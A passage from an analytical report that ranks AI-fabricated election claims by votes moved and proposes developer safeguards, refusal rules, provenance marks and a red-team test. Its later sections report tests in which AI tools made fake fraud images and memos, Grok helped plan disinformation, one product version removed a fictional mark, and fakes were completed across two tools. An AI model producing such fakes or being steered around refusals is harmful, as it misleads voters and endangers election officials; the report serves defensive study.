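| Party leader's changed position | The leader | Very, unless the leader often changes position |
| Candidate's withdrawal | The candidate | Very |
| Wrong date or polling place | The election office | Very, for people who trust the office |
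| Scandal in a supposed private recording | The accused, and anyone else supposedly present | Not very |
| Rigged count | The officials accused of rigging it | Not very, except perhaps from the voter's own party |

The claims in the first four rows can be discredited within hours if the right person denies them and the denial reaches the people who saw the fake. Macri denied the fake withdrawal the same night. For the remaining two, journalists and technical experts have to show that the evidence is fabricated, which takes longer and convinces fewer people. An alibi can help against a fake scandal if the clip gives a date and place, but if it gives neither, there is nothing to check.

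### Warnings, labels and fact-checks

The week-long experiment with the Pelosi and Buma clips also tested two defences. Some participants read general tips on spotting fabricated news before watching the video, and others read a fact-check straight afterwards. According to Petrova, the tips had almost no effect. The fact-check made people less likely to believe the footage but didn't repair the politicians' reputations.

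Fact-checks did help in Dan's experiment. One possible reason for the difference is that few people believed the Pelosi and Buma clips. A fact-check can only undo damage that depends on belief, so there may have been little to undo. Another is that the fact-checks of those clips argued point by point against what the politicians seemed to say. A reader who learns that an anti-immigrant speech is inaccurate may still think the politician gave it. Both explanations are guesses, and an experiment could test them by comparing a rebuttal of the speech with a plain statement that the politician never gave it.

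The evidence on general education is also mixed. In Barari and colleagues' second experiment, participants with better digital skills detected more deepfakes, but giving people information about deepfakes or prompting them to think about accuracy helped only sometimes, and only somewhat. Digital skills build up over years, and a short warning doesn't replace them. Amacher and colleagues likewise found that familiarity with deepfakes gave no protection.

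Labels are even less effective on arguments. In *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages*, Hedrih (2026) describes an experiment in which over 1,500 Americans read messages about public policies, some labeled as written by AI and others as written by a human expert. Most participants believed the labels, but the messages moved opinions by almost 10 points whichever label they carried. That is reasonable, because knowing who wrote an argument for paying student athletes doesn't change how good it is.

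A faked endorsement is different because its persuasive effect comes entirely from the person who supposedly gave it. A label reading "this person never said this" should remove most of that effect, whereas "made with AI" might not. Campaigns also use AI to dramatise real statements, as in the first Talarico ad, so viewers can't tell from a "made with AI" label that the endorsement is false.

### The Slovak recording

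In Slovakia's parliamentary election of September 2023, one claim was hard to deny, and the rules made corrections harder to spread. Two days before the vote, an audio recording appeared on the messaging service Telegram. In it, two voices that sounded like Michal Šimečka, leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, and the journalist Monika Tódová discussed how to rig the election.

CEDMO's *How AI-generated content influenced parliamentary elections in Slovakia* traces how it spread. Štefan Harabin, a former politician and Supreme Court judge, shared it in a Telegram post that got more than 13,000 views. Peter Marček, a former member of parliament, was important in spreading it on Facebook, where at least 100,000 people saw it. It had another 30,000 views on Instagram and also circulated on WhatsApp and by email. The investigation into its origin ended at a private Telegram account.

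Šimečka and Tódová quickly denied the conversation, and AFP published a fact-check the day the recording appeared, pointing out unnatural speech and unintelligible passages. But the only people who could deny the conversation were the two the recording accused. The recording also came out during the 48 hours before the election, when Slovak law bans campaigning. In The Dial's *How to Deepfake an Election*, Tódová said friends had written to her about college-educated colleagues who believed the recording and were sharing it.

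Šimečka's party lost to Smer, led by Robert Fico, who had promised to end military aid to Ukraine. Because an exit poll had put Šimečka ahead, some journalists called it the first election that a deepfake had swung. De Nadal and Jančárik (2024), in *Beyond the deepfake hype*, dispute this. They argue that the exit poll probably understated Fico's support because his distrustful supporters were less willing to talk to pollsters. They also point to years of pro-Russian disinformation, long-standing sympathy for Russia and fatigue with the war in Ukraine. Only 18% of Slovaks trusted their government before the election.

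The vote totals also count against the claim. Smer finished about five percentage points ahead, a margin of nearly 150,000 votes. To create that lead, the recording would have had to move almost 75,000 people directly from Šimečka's party to Fico's. That is more than half of the 130,000 or so known views on Facebook and Instagram. Private messages could have made the real audience much larger, but even if 500,000 people heard the recording and 40% believed it, more than a third of the believers would have had to switch. Many of those most ready to believe it were probably voting for Fico or his allies anyway.

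It could also have worked by bringing Fico's supporters out to vote. Afifi argues in *The Mobilising Effect of AI-Generated Misinformation* that it did, but calls the analysis speculative because the data weren't available. Nobody seems to have since tested the idea with evidence on individual voters.

De Nadal and Jančárik don't conclude that the recording was harmless. Researchers can't easily see what circulates in encrypted messages, and politicians who share a fake give it an audience that an anonymous account wouldn't have. Many Slovaks were also ready to believe the recording, as CEDMO had found that 53% thought somebody could manipulate the election. The recording may have done more to confirm that suspicion than to change votes, though all the relevant parties accepted the result.

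### When politicians call real evidence fake

Šimečka and Tódová were telling the truth when they said the recording was fake, but a politician can make the same claim about a genuine one. Legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron called the benefit of doing so the liar's dividend. The more fakes people know about, the easier it should be to dismiss genuine evidence as fake.

Williamson's *How politicians' claims of "fake news" undermine political accountability* summarises five experiments in which Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natalia Bueno tested this with over 15,000 American adults. Participants read about or watched a real politician making an embarrassing or inappropriate statement. Some then read a response in which the politician falsely called the story misinformation and either said that nobody can know what is true any more or blamed opponents.

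In one of the studies, 44% of people who saw no response from the politician said they wouldn't support the politician. That fell to 32–34% among people who read a false claim that the story was misinformation, whichever version they read. The claim also worked on supporters of the other party. It worked better than an apology, but only slightly better than falsely denying the story. People who read the misinformation claim weren't consistently less likely to believe the scandal, and a fact-check that exposed the lie removed the benefit.

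The claims mostly failed when participants had seen video, but the researchers collected their data in 2021 and 2022, before convincing AI video became common. Grohmann, Halle and Appel tested such claims again in Germany in early 2024, in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*. They showed 182 people a genuine clip of one of two American state politicians slurring a speech, with an allegation that the politician was drunk. Participants then read either an apology or a false claim that the video was a deepfake.

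Participants rated the two politicians' leadership ability at 4.4 and 4.1 on a seven-point scale when they lied, compared with 3.0 for both when they apologised. People who read the false claim were also more inclined to think the video was manipulated, but that explained only about a sixth of the advantage. Much of the rest may be the damage done by apologising, which meant admitting to being drunk at work. The experiment had no group that read no response, so it can't separate how much lying helped from how much apologising hurt. Most participants were students, and few could have known either politician.

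Political loyalty can produce the same doubt without any prompting. In the second 2020 experiment, according to Washington University in St. Louis, only 20% of Democrats thought genuine footage of Barack Obama hinting at a post-election deal with Russia's president was authentic, compared with 50% of Republicans. Hameleers and Marquart (2023), in *It's Nothing but a Deepfake!*, found that calling an authentic political speech misinformation also made it less credible, and the effect was still there three days later.

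But false denials can fail badly. In 2023 the Sudanese politician Mubarak Ardol dismissed a leaked recording of himself and two others as AI-generated. Mohamed (2025), in *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes*, analysed 105 of the most-liked comments on his statement and found that 91.4% distrusted it. Many argued that AI couldn't yet imitate overlapping voices, local slang and private jokes, and others cited his reputation. Popular comments aren't a representative sample of public opinion, and the argument about overlapping voices is getting weaker as the tools improve.

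A leader whose ally defects has an obvious reason to call the defection a fake. If the defector went public, this should fail quickly, because the defector can repeat the statement on live television. It is more likely to work in the last hours before a vote, or where a legal silence keeps the defector off the air. It is most likely to work against a leaked private recording in which a politician condemns the leader, because the politician and the leader may both want people to think the recording is fake, and there may be no other witnesses.

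## Ranking the claim types

The evidence gives only a range for most terms in the formula for votes moved, so the table below gives a low, a central and a high value for each type of claim. It splits two of the five types because a defection works differently from an expected endorsement, and a false withdrawal works differently from a false notice about when or where to vote. It omits claims that the count was rigged because they usually come too late to move votes.

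The letter after each number shows where it comes from. M means researchers measured it in an experiment on something similar, R means it comes from real elections, and A means it is an assumption. Persistence here accounts for both fading and people who hear a denial before they vote.

| Claim | Belief rate (%) | Effect if believed (points) | Persistence over two days (%) | Persistence over a month (%) |
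|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's changed position | 11M / 39M / 70A | 0A / 1A / 3A | 10A / 25A / 90A | 0M / 1A / 18M |
| Expected endorsement | 59M / 70M / 79M | 0M / 1R / 10M | 10A / 25A / 90A | 0M / 1A / 18M |
| Defection or cross-party endorsement | 11M / 39M / 70A | 0A / 3R / 16M | 10A / 25A / 90A | 0M / 1A / 18M |
| Scandal or extreme statement | 23M / 42M / 60A | 0M / 3A / 10A | 25R / 50R / 90A | 0M / 2A / 18A |
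| Candidate's withdrawal | 11M / 20A / 40A | 10A / 40A / 50A | 10A / 50A / 90A | 0A / 0A / 5A |
| Wrong date or cancelled vote | 1A / 5A / 20A | 10A / 50A / 100A | 10A / 50A / 90A | 0A / 0A / 5A |
| Wrong polling place | 20A / 40A / 80A | 0R / 2R / 3R | 10A / 50A / 90A | 0A / 0A / 5A |
| Ordinary policy argument | 42M / 59M / 79M | 0M / 1M / 3M | 50A / 70M / 90A | 7M / 15A / 50M |

Of the 96 values, 59 are assumptions, including everything in the row for a wrong date.

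The estimate of how long a scandal's effect lasts comes from research on campaign advertising. *How Quickly We Forget* (Hill, Lo and colleagues, 2013) compared where and when ads ran with surveys of voters in the 2000 presidential race and the 2006 races for governor, Senate and House. Half of an ad's effect was gone after about four days in the presidential race. In the other races this took one or two days, so between a quarter and a half of the effect would be left after two days. A small part of the presidential effect lasted at least six weeks.

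The effects of arguments last longer. In *Repeated Messaging Increases the Durability of Political Persuasion*, 32% of the effect of a single message about climate change remained after a week, and 6–8% of people were still persuaded after eight weeks. The 15% estimate for one month is a guess between those two figures.

The 25% for endorsements, defections and leaders' statements is based on the assumptions that half of the effect fades in two days and that a denial reaches half of the people who believe the claim. The 40 points for a withdrawal is based on the assumptions that half of the believers support the candidate and that four in five of those supporters give up on the candidate.

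The 10-point estimate for an endorsement comes from a primary. In *Kingmakers or Cheerleaders?*, Kousser, Lucas and Masket (2015) measured how much the Democratic Party's endorsement helped candidates in California in 2012. They gave 1,000 Californians a made-up ballot with two Democrats and randomly chose which one had the party's backing. They also compared real candidates who had barely won the party's internal endorsement vote with those who had barely lost it. Both methods gave about 10 points, though the result was barely statistically significant.

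### How many people see it

The table has no column for exposure because nobody has measured it by type of claim. Exposure seems to depend a lot on who shares a fake and whether anybody pays to spread it.

The best view counts so far come from the 2025 Canadian election. Livernoche and colleagues looked up how many views each post on X had six months later. The images their detector flagged as AI-made together drew 0.5% of the views, and nearly half of those images were benign or nonpolitical. The accounts that posted the most fakes had modest followings, and the few large accounts that posted any did so rarely. Realistic fabrications drew more views than most other political fakes, so they conclude that a few credible fakes are a bigger threat than a large number of fakes.

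That conclusion fits the Macri video, but the study covers only images on social media, so it provides no evidence about video, audio, private messages or television. Television matters in the United States, where campaigns can pay to reach viewers.

*43% of voters say they've been fooled by AI ads this campaign* (Rafferty, 2026) reports a poll that could count only people who later realized they had been fooled. Some of them may have meant only that they hadn't noticed an ad used AI, so the 43% is not a belief rate for the formula.

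The best demonstration of how much exposure matters comes from vaccines. Allen, Watts and Rand (2024), in *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook*, wanted to know which links on Facebook had put Americans off the COVID-19 vaccine in early 2021. They worked in three steps:

- They showed survey participants headlines from 130 vaccine stories, some true and some false, and measured how each changed people's intention to get vaccinated. What predicted the effect was how strongly a headline suggested that the vaccine harms people's health.
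- They used ratings from another group of people and a language-processing model to predict the effect of all 13,206 widely viewed vaccine links.
- They multiplied each link's predicted effect by the number of Facebook users who had viewed it.

Links that fact-checkers had flagged as false did more damage per view than unflagged stories that cast doubt on the vaccine. But CIDRAP's *Truthful yet misleading Facebook posts drove COVID vaccine reluctance* reports that the flagged links got only 8.7 million of the 2.7 billion views. Across all of Facebook's American users, they lowered vaccination intentions by 0.05 percentage points, while the unflagged stories lowered them by 2.28, about 46 times as much. One true story about a doctor who died two weeks after his vaccination had 54.9 million views, according to MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm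 on Facebook* (2024). That is more than six times the total for all the flagged links.

These are predictions about what people intend to do, and they add up the effects of separate headlines as if none faded, but a 46-fold gap leaves a lot of room for error. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) also note in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that exposure tends to vary far more across digital content than persuasiveness does.

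The ranking holds only if each type of claim reaches the same number of people. If a fabricated scandal has a tenth of the effect per viewer that a fabricated withdrawal has, it still moves more votes when it reaches more than ten times as many people.

Allen's results also show a limit of any ranking of fabrications. Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* (2024) quotes her on the most popular Facebook story before the 2020 election, which reported that military ballots, mostly votes for Trump, had been found in the trash. The story involved only nine ballots, but it was true, so no defence against synthetic claims would have caught it.

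### Two elections

Suppose that 10 million people vote in a national race decided by 100,000 votes, and that a tenth of them saw a fabricated claim a month earlier. Under the table's central values for a scandal, 42% of those million viewers believe the claim, 3% of the believers change their vote, and 2% of that effect remains after a month, which leaves 252 votes moved.

Now suppose that 50,000 people vote in a local party primary between two candidates, and that 250 votes separate them. Again a tenth of the voters see the fabrication, but only two days before the vote. Voters know little about the candidates, so some effects should be larger than the central values:

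- 10 points for an endorsement by the party's leadership, as in California;
- 16 points for a defection, as in Kenya;
- 5 points for a scandal, which works out at about as much per viewer as the 2018 ads for lower offices;
- 2 points for a policy argument;
- 3 points for a wrong polling place, because it is too late to vote by post.

| Claim | Votes moved, national race, a month before | Votes moved, local primary, two days before |
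|---|---|---|
| Candidate's withdrawal | 0 | 200 |
| Expected endorsement | 70 | 88 |
| Defection or cross-party endorsement | 117 | 78 |
| Wrong date or cancelled vote | 0 | 63 |
| Scandal or extreme statement | 252 | 53 |
| Ordinary policy argument | 885 | 41 |
| Wrong polling place | 0 | 30 |
| Leader's changed position | 39 | 5 |

A month before the national vote, the ranking hardly matters, because even the policy argument shifts fewer votes than 1% of the winning margin. It comes first only because the effect of arguments fades slowly. A false claim that a candidate has withdrawn affects only people who vote early, because anyone else would have to miss a month of campaigning to still believe it on election day.

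In the primary, the fake withdrawal ranks first, and it is the only claim that could change the winner by itself. If half of the 200 supporters switch to the other candidate and half stay home, the margin changes by 300 votes. The 88 votes from a fake endorsement would change it by 176 if all 88 voters switched candidates.

Timing explains more of the difference than size does. If the national withdrawal claim appeared two days before the vote rather than a month before, the central values would give 40,000 votes. That is surely too high, because a famous candidate's denial would be on every channel within the hour. The table's low values for belief and persistence give 4,400 votes, which is still far more than any of the claims made a month before the vote.

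### Which assumptions matter most

The primary is the better test because the order could affect the result there. Changing one value at a time, within the table's ranges, shows how stable each position in the ranking is.

The wrong-date claim has the least certain rank of those that could come first. Changing only the share of viewers who believe it moves it from seventh place (13 votes at 1%) to first (250 votes at 20%). No experiment has measured that share. Researchers could measure it without deceiving anyone for long by showing survey participants a false notice about an imaginary election and correcting it at the end.

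The fake withdrawal's rank depends on how many believers hear the denial in time. If nine in ten do, the withdrawal falls from first place to sixth, moving 40 votes. If a denial reaches almost nobody and little of the effect fades, a fake endorsement moves 315 votes and a fake defection 281, enough for either to overtake the withdrawal.

If all the claims reach audiences of the same size, a scandal never ranks above second, whichever single value changes. But if a campaign puts it on local television and half of the voters see it, it moves 263 votes and ranks first. So the money spent spreading a claim can matter as much as its content.

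A fabricated change in a leader's position stays at or near the bottom of the ranking in any contest between candidates, but a ballot measure is different. If 5,000 of the party's supporters saw the fake and those who believed it moved by 8 points, it would shift 39 votes instead of 5. Which leader the fake shows would matter too. Particle.news' *New Poll Shows Trump Endorsement Drives Supporters to Accept Higher Taxes* describes a randomised experiment in which Trump's backing for a policy moved his supporters more than other Republican politicians' backing did, on some measures more than twice as much.

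### Do fabricated defections come first?

There is a good argument that a surprising endorsement persuades more of the people who believe it, since surprising newspaper endorsements moved about three times as many readers as expected ones, as Calvert's theory predicts. In the national example, the defection therefore moves 117 votes and the expected endorsement 70, even though fewer people believe the defection.

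The 2022 Republican primaries also seem to support the argument. *Who Decides?* finds that candidates for governor and Senate got about 10 points more of the vote when Trump endorsed them and about 6 points less when he endorsed an opponent. By that estimate, an endorser who moved from one candidate to the other would be worth 16 points, the same as in the Kenyan experiment. But Trump may have picked candidates who were going to do well anyway, so the true figure is probably lower.

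Other evidence conflicts with this. The party's endorsement helped mainstream Democrats most, although Kousser and colleagues had thought it might help a business-friendly Democrat most because voters would find it more surprising. Trump's refusal to back the invented candidate Terry Mitchell had no effect, and LSE reports that Republicans cared more about whether the candidate shared their policies than about Trump's endorsement.

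Real defections don't settle the question. Liz Cheney, a former Republican congresswoman, campaigned for Kamala Harris in Ripon, Wisconsin, where the Republican Party began. Harris took 45% of the city's vote, according to The Nation (2024), which called the effort a fiasco. Joe Biden had won 46.6% there in 2020, but Harris's national share was about three points lower than his, so Ripon moved less than the country did. One small city can't show whether Cheney helped, hurt or made no difference.

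Ranking fabricated defections first therefore assumes that people would believe one about as often as they believed the out-of-character Pelosi clips, and that those who believed it would follow the defector. Neither assumption has been tested. If half of the believers turned against the defector instead, the defection in the local primary would fall from third place to sixth.

Timing may also count against it. NPR's *How Trump's 'Complete and Total Endorsement' has reshaped the Republican Party* (2026) found that Trump's average primary endorsement now comes about seven months before the vote, compared with seven weeks in 2018. If he has already endorsed someone, a fake switch in the last weekend contradicts something voters may have known for months. A fake endorsement would be easier to believe in a race where he has stayed out.

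On this evidence, defections belong in the upper half of the ranking for late, low-profile races, alongside ordinary endorsements. The gap between the two in the primary (78 votes against 88) is much smaller than the uncertainty in either number. Both rank below fake withdrawals, though that placement also relies on assumptions.

### Common mistakes in ranking

The most realistic fakes are not necessarily the ones to defend against first. Realism probably does help a fake spread, judging by the Canadian images. But the Pelosi clips used the same footage, and the share of people who accepted them still differed by about 30 points depending on what she said. A wrong election date needs no footage. *Generative Propaganda* also concludes that photorealism isn't the main risk. AI contributes more by making manipulation cheaper to spread in many languages and formats, and harder to detect.

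Press coverage is another bad guide. Journalists write about fakes that are shocking or feature famous people, and those fakes are quickly denied. Academic papers such as *Microtargeted propaganda by foreign actors* (2025) still mention the 2019 deepfake of Boris Johnson endorsing Jeremy Corbyn, though its makers meant it as a warning about deepfakes. The fake claims that two independent candidates in Bangladesh had withdrawn are far less well known, but they were much more likely to make a candidate lose.

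A ranking based on survey results would be different, with persuasive chatbots at the top. In experiments by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, a text conversation with an AI moved opinions by 12.9 points, of which 1.9 remained when the same people were asked again five to ten months later. The participants had agreed to a conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes. Velez and colleagues compare their result of 0.034 standard deviations with an average of 0.45 across nine survey trials in which chatbots argued people out of conspiracy theories. Ranking threats by the survey figure would overrate hidden persuasion by a factor of about thirteen. A survey-based ranking would also place a leader's changed position too high, because surveys on it mostly measure opinions about policies rather than votes.

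Finally, the formula counts only votes. It gives a score of zero to a fake ballot-stuffing video released the day after the election, although fraud claims lower confidence in elections even among people who reject them. Such claims can also put people in danger. *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026) cites Larry Norden of the Brennan Center as saying that election officials increasingly face threats of violence because of misinformation, some of it supported by AI.

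It is better to list harms such as threats to officials separately from the vote estimates, because combining them would require a value judgement about how many lost votes equal one threatened official. Fake evidence of a rigged count and fake reports of danger at polling places would rank near the top of this second list. A wrong election date belongs on both lists, since it deprives people of their vote even if the margin stays the same.

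## What AI developers should guard first

Developers can stop a fabrication before anybody sees it, but someone they refuse can still turn to another company's tool, use ordinary editing software or type the claim by hand. Refusing therefore does the most good when the tool would supply what makes the claim believable, such as a candidate's voice or a convincing official notice.

Going by the ranking, developers should start with false claims that a candidate has withdrawn and false notices about when, where or whether to vote. Fake evidence of fraud and false reports of danger at polling places belong in the same group because they do harm beyond lost votes. Realistic fakes of endorsements, defections and secretly recorded scandals come next. Ordinary policy arguments need no special rule. The public tests that researchers ran before the 2026 midterms covered only part of the first group.

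### What the Brennan Center found

The fullest tests come from the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, which ran them between February and August 2026. The researchers first posed as people sympathetic to election conspiracy theories, borrowing from the profiles and posts of real election deniers. They put false claims about rigged machines, mass fraud and noncitizen voting to six chatbots. Ahmed reports that all six rejected the claims, even when pressed.

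The chatbots were less reliable on details. Half of their responses contained an inaccuracy or a bad citation, and a third contained a factual error, according to Hendrix. Claude, for example, correctly dismissed the idea that bribing one election worker could rig an election, but wrongly added that officials count ballots only when party observers are present.

The chatbots could also use years of published rebuttals, since the same few fraud stories return at every election. No such rebuttals exist when a fabricated withdrawal or scandal first appears. On 20 October, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video that was probably AI-made falsely accused James Talarico of misconduct. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* links the video to Russia. Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated falsehoods from it, so a voter who doubted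 the video and checked with one of those tools could have ended up more likely to believe it.

The Brennan Center's results were much worse for images, audio and video. Every tool the researchers tried made convincing false content, including a picture of someone stuffing mail ballots into a drop box and a federal memo reporting millions of ineligible voters. Most chatbots refused to help plan such material in bulk. xAI's Grok did help, writing in one reply that its rules didn't list election disinformation among disallowed activities.

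The researchers then showed the chatbots the fakes and asked whether they were authentic. Most got it wrong, even about images they had made. Some credited a fake photograph to a real person.

In October the centre repeated its image tests on six generators. Ahmed and Doyle (2026), in *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever*, found real improvement only at OpenAI. When asked for fraud scenes, ChatGPT now made cartoon-style pictures, whereas earlier in the year it had occasionally made realistic ones. Google's Gemini had stopped putting a visible watermark on its images. Meta AI produced a fake executive order on mail voting that it had refused to make in April, though some of the text was garbled.

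In the tests, versions of the same product also had different safeguards. In the first round, a slower version of ChatGPT would make a fake Homeland Security memo only with a mark showing it was fictional, and refused to remove the mark. The faster version removed it. OpenAI had fixed this by October. Differences between companies are harder to fix. Runway, which makes video and image tools, left the incriminating detail out of one fake, but the researchers got Gemini to add it.

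Reporters who tried the tools got mixed results. In *ChatGPT’s Election-Related Anti-Deepfake Measures Are Intriguing, but Incomplete* (Pearl, 2026), Gemini refused to make a fake picture of ballot tampering, even though the Brennan Center thought Gemini had got worse. ChatGPT's cartoon rule held for a CNET reporter but failed on Pearl's first attempt. One attempt can show that a safeguard sometimes fails, but not how often.

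All the examples Ahmed describes concern voting or fraud. None is a fabricated endorsement, defection or withdrawal, so the tests provide no evidence about the claim ranked first for a late, low-profile race.

*Le nouveau générateur d'images d'OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* (2026), by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, found that OpenAI's new image generator illustrated false claims about midterm candidates in 80% of cases. OpenAI had improved most on fraud scenes, but its generator still made most of the disparaging pictures requested. This is probably because OpenAI's cartoon rule applies to images of election interference and images that may discourage voting, and a picture that disgraces a candidate is neither. It is unclear whether the rule would catch a fake image of a candidate's withdrawal.

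An earlier test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate got a lower figure. It ran 40 requests on each of four image tools, and 41% of the results supported election disinformation, according to Neowin's *AI tools like ChatGPT Plus and Midjourney are generating fake election images*. The two tests used different requests, so the figures don't show a trend.

### What the companies' rules cover

The table compares the companies' election policies. It is based on OpenAI's statement, as updated in October, Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (April 2026), and, for the other companies, Bernard's June comparison.

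| Company | Faking a candidate | Campaign content | Voting information |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Bans deception about the origin of AI content | Bans mass-produced messages for or against a candidate; allows planning and everyday writing | Bans discouraging people from voting; supplies official details inside ChatGPT |
| Anthropic | Bans fake content meant to influence politics | Allows campaign content; bans deceptive campaigns | Bans misleading claims about voting; shows a link to an outside voter guide |
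| Google | Search and advertising rules against manipulated media; likeness detection for politicians on YouTube | No AI-specific rule reported | Links to official sources |
| Meta | Terms for its Llama models ban disinformation | Labels AI-generated material in ads | General rules against election interference |
| xAI | No clear election policy | No clear election policy; its chatbot will endorse candidates | No clear election policy |

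Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's statement mentions fabricated endorsements or withdrawals, and Bernard reports no rule about them at the other companies. Broader bans on deception presumably cover these fabrications, but the people who train a model can't tell from a broad ban which requests to treat as most serious.

OpenAI's rules on impersonation were more specific in 2024. OpenAI had ChatGPT refuse to make images of real people, including politicians, and barred developers from building chatbots that posed as candidates or local governments. Its 2026 election statement doesn't repeat either rule.

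Bernard's comparison has less detail on voice and video tools. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, has election-specific rules and some safeguards to enforce them. Google's election page doesn't discuss how the company prevents deceptive use of Veo, its video generator. This omission is serious because the fake Macri withdrawal was a video and the New Hampshire robocall was a cloned voice.

OpenAI and Anthropic both rely for voting information on Democracy Works, a non-profit that compiles election details with state and local officials. They have good reason to, since a chatbot that gives someone the wrong polling date has made a synthetic political claim, even if its developer didn't intend it to. The day before the midterms, McQue (2026) reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that chatbots were still getting voting facts wrong and recommending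 candidates. On election day, OpenAI also launched an operations centre to monitor misinformation (WPXI, *Election 2026*, 2026).

### Refuse, alter, mark or allow

An AI tool can refuse a request, alter the result so that nobody takes it for evidence, label the result as AI-made, or comply. The right choice depends on how the claim causes harm and on who else might make the same request for honest reasons.

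| Claim | What the tool should do | What is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate's withdrawal | Refuse realistic media and fake news reports; allow plain draft statements | Some realistic satire |
| Wrong date, cancelled vote or wrong polling place | Refuse a notice that conflicts with official information | Genuine last-minute changes that the official data doesn't yet include |
| Fake fraud, or danger at a polling place | Alter images to cartoons; refuse realistic video, audio and documents | Realistic pictures for news features and staff training |
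| Endorsement or defection | Refuse a real person's face or voice without their consent; allow cartoons | Realistic parody, and ads that re-create real endorsements |
| Scandal or extreme statement | Refuse anything that looks like a leaked recording; alter the rest to cartoons | Many of the AI attack ads of 2026 |
| Leader's changed position | Treat like an endorsement, with most care before a ballot measure | Realistic parody |
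| Ordinary policy argument | Allow | Nothing |

The rule for withdrawal announcements is split because candidates do withdraw, and their staff need to write the statement. A plain draft gives a hoaxer little they couldn't type themselves, but a video of the candidate reading it, or a copy of a broadcaster's bulletin like the Irish one, adds a source that viewers trust.

False voting notices are the easiest case because they can be checked against correct information. A developer that already has the Democracy Works data could compare the date and place in a requested notice with the official ones, comply if they match, and otherwise refuse and point to the election office. This check would also block an election office that has just moved a polling place after a flood, so verified officials should be able to override it.

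Endorsements and defections can share a rule because they rank too close together to justify separate ones. A rule for surprising endorsements would also require the model to judge what voters find surprising. Consent is hard to verify in a free chatbot but easier for a voice company that knows who its customers are.

Turning a picture into a cartoon makes most sense when the harm depends on people believing the picture. OpenAI's head of elections, Josh Lawson, told CNET that the aim was to "degrade the evidentiary value of an image", according to Pearl. A cartoon of burning ballots is poor evidence of fraud. Cartoons may protect a politician's reputation less well, because the Pelosi clips lowered her ratings even though viewers mostly doubted them. Nobody seems to have tested whether a cartoon of a scandal also lowers ratings. For audio, the nearest equivalent is replacing the politician's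 voice with a generic one.

The rule on scandals would restrict campaigns most, though many of the 2026 attack ads were so crude that a cartoon would have made the same point. A mark could be enough for an ad like the first one about Talarico, in which his double reads out posts he really wrote, if it also made clear that he never recorded them.

Altering a picture also does less harm than refusing to make it when the filter flags a harmless request by mistake. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) reports that the company's image tools make more than 3 billion pictures a week. Suppose, for illustration, that 3,000 of those requests are for dangerous election fakes, and that a filter catches 99% of them but also wrongly flags one harmless request in 10,000. It would stop 2,970 fakes and about 300,000 harmless pictures, or roughly 100 for every fake. Refusing those harmless requests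 would leave the users with nothing, while drawing cartoons instead would still give many of them something they can use.

Developers miss some abuse when they judge requests one at a time. Ahmed describes how OpenAI stopped Iranian operatives who had used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized news outlets. A request to write a news story in a reporter's voice is usually innocent, and the pattern of abuse appears only across an account's activity. For text in particular, developers therefore need people who investigate accounts as well as a model that refuses harmful requests.

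### Provenance data and watermarks

Provenance data is information attached to a file that records how it was made, including whether AI made it. The main industry standard is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. Under this standard, the tool that makes a file writes details about it into the metadata (descriptive information stored alongside the picture) and adds a cryptographic signature, which shows whether anyone has changed those details since.

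A watermark is part of the picture or sound itself. Google's SynthID, which OpenAI has also adopted for its images, is an invisible pattern that a detector can read. Metadata holds more information but is easily lost, for instance when someone takes a screenshot. The SynthID pattern can survive a screenshot, though Bernard notes that a determined person can strip both the watermark and the metadata.

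California's AI Transparency Act took effect on 2 August 2026. It requires companies to attach provenance data to the images they generate and to offer the public free tools for detecting synthetic media. The Brennan Center's Larry Norden pointed out to Hendrix that the act doesn't require one company's data to be readable by another's tools. OpenAI's public checker, for example, looks for SynthID watermarks from OpenAI, so someone with a suspicious picture may have to try several companies' checkers.

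The law has done little so far for people who ask a chatbot instead. *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law* (Ahmed, 2026) found that most chatbots don't look for the labels the law requires. Norden said Gemini was the exception. It read the metadata, got better at identifying AI images, and described what it had found without claiming certainty. Other developers could do the same without better detection methods.

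A missing mark is only weak evidence that a picture is real. If 500 of 1,000 suspicious pictures are AI-made and half of those carry a mark the checker can read, the checker finds 250 of them. The remaining 750 pictures include the other 250 AI-made ones, so a picture with no readable mark still has a one in three chance of being AI-made. The real chance may be higher, since people who mean to deceive have a reason to choose tools that leave no mark.

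Written claims are even harder to trace. The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* points out that chatbot text has no provenance system comparable to the one for images. Google apparently watermarks its text too, but a single false sentence about a polling date is probably too short to carry a reliable mark, and anyone can retype it.

Provenance data also can't show whether a claim is true. A real photograph with a false caption passes every check, and a harmless campaign poster made with AI fails. Developers should mark everything their tools make, because marking takes little effort and helps investigators, but they shouldn't allow a fake announcement that a candidate has withdrawn just because it is marked.

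### A test a developer could run

Developers could build on parts of two existing tests. Anthropic pairs 300 harmful election requests with 300 legitimate ones. In April, Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all 600 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to all but one (99.8%). In longer simulated conversations, where the tester pursues an influence operation step by step, Opus scored 94% and Sonnet 90%. Those conversations were also a harder task, but a developer who tests only single requests will probably overrate its safeguards.

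ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) tested six models with 20 questions about each of ten US states, in English and Spanish, for a total of 400 per model. For each state, 15 were ordinary voter questions and five raised disputed claims. Developers should run a similar test alongside the one below to catch a model's own mistakes about voting.

The test below varies four things:

- nine kinds of claim: the five to guard against first (withdrawals, wrong dates or cancelled votes, wrong polling places, fake fraud and fake danger), then expected endorsements, defections, scandals and leaders' changed positions;
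- text, images, audio and video;
- three languages, including at least one that the developer's safety staff don't speak;
- the fast and slow versions of the product.

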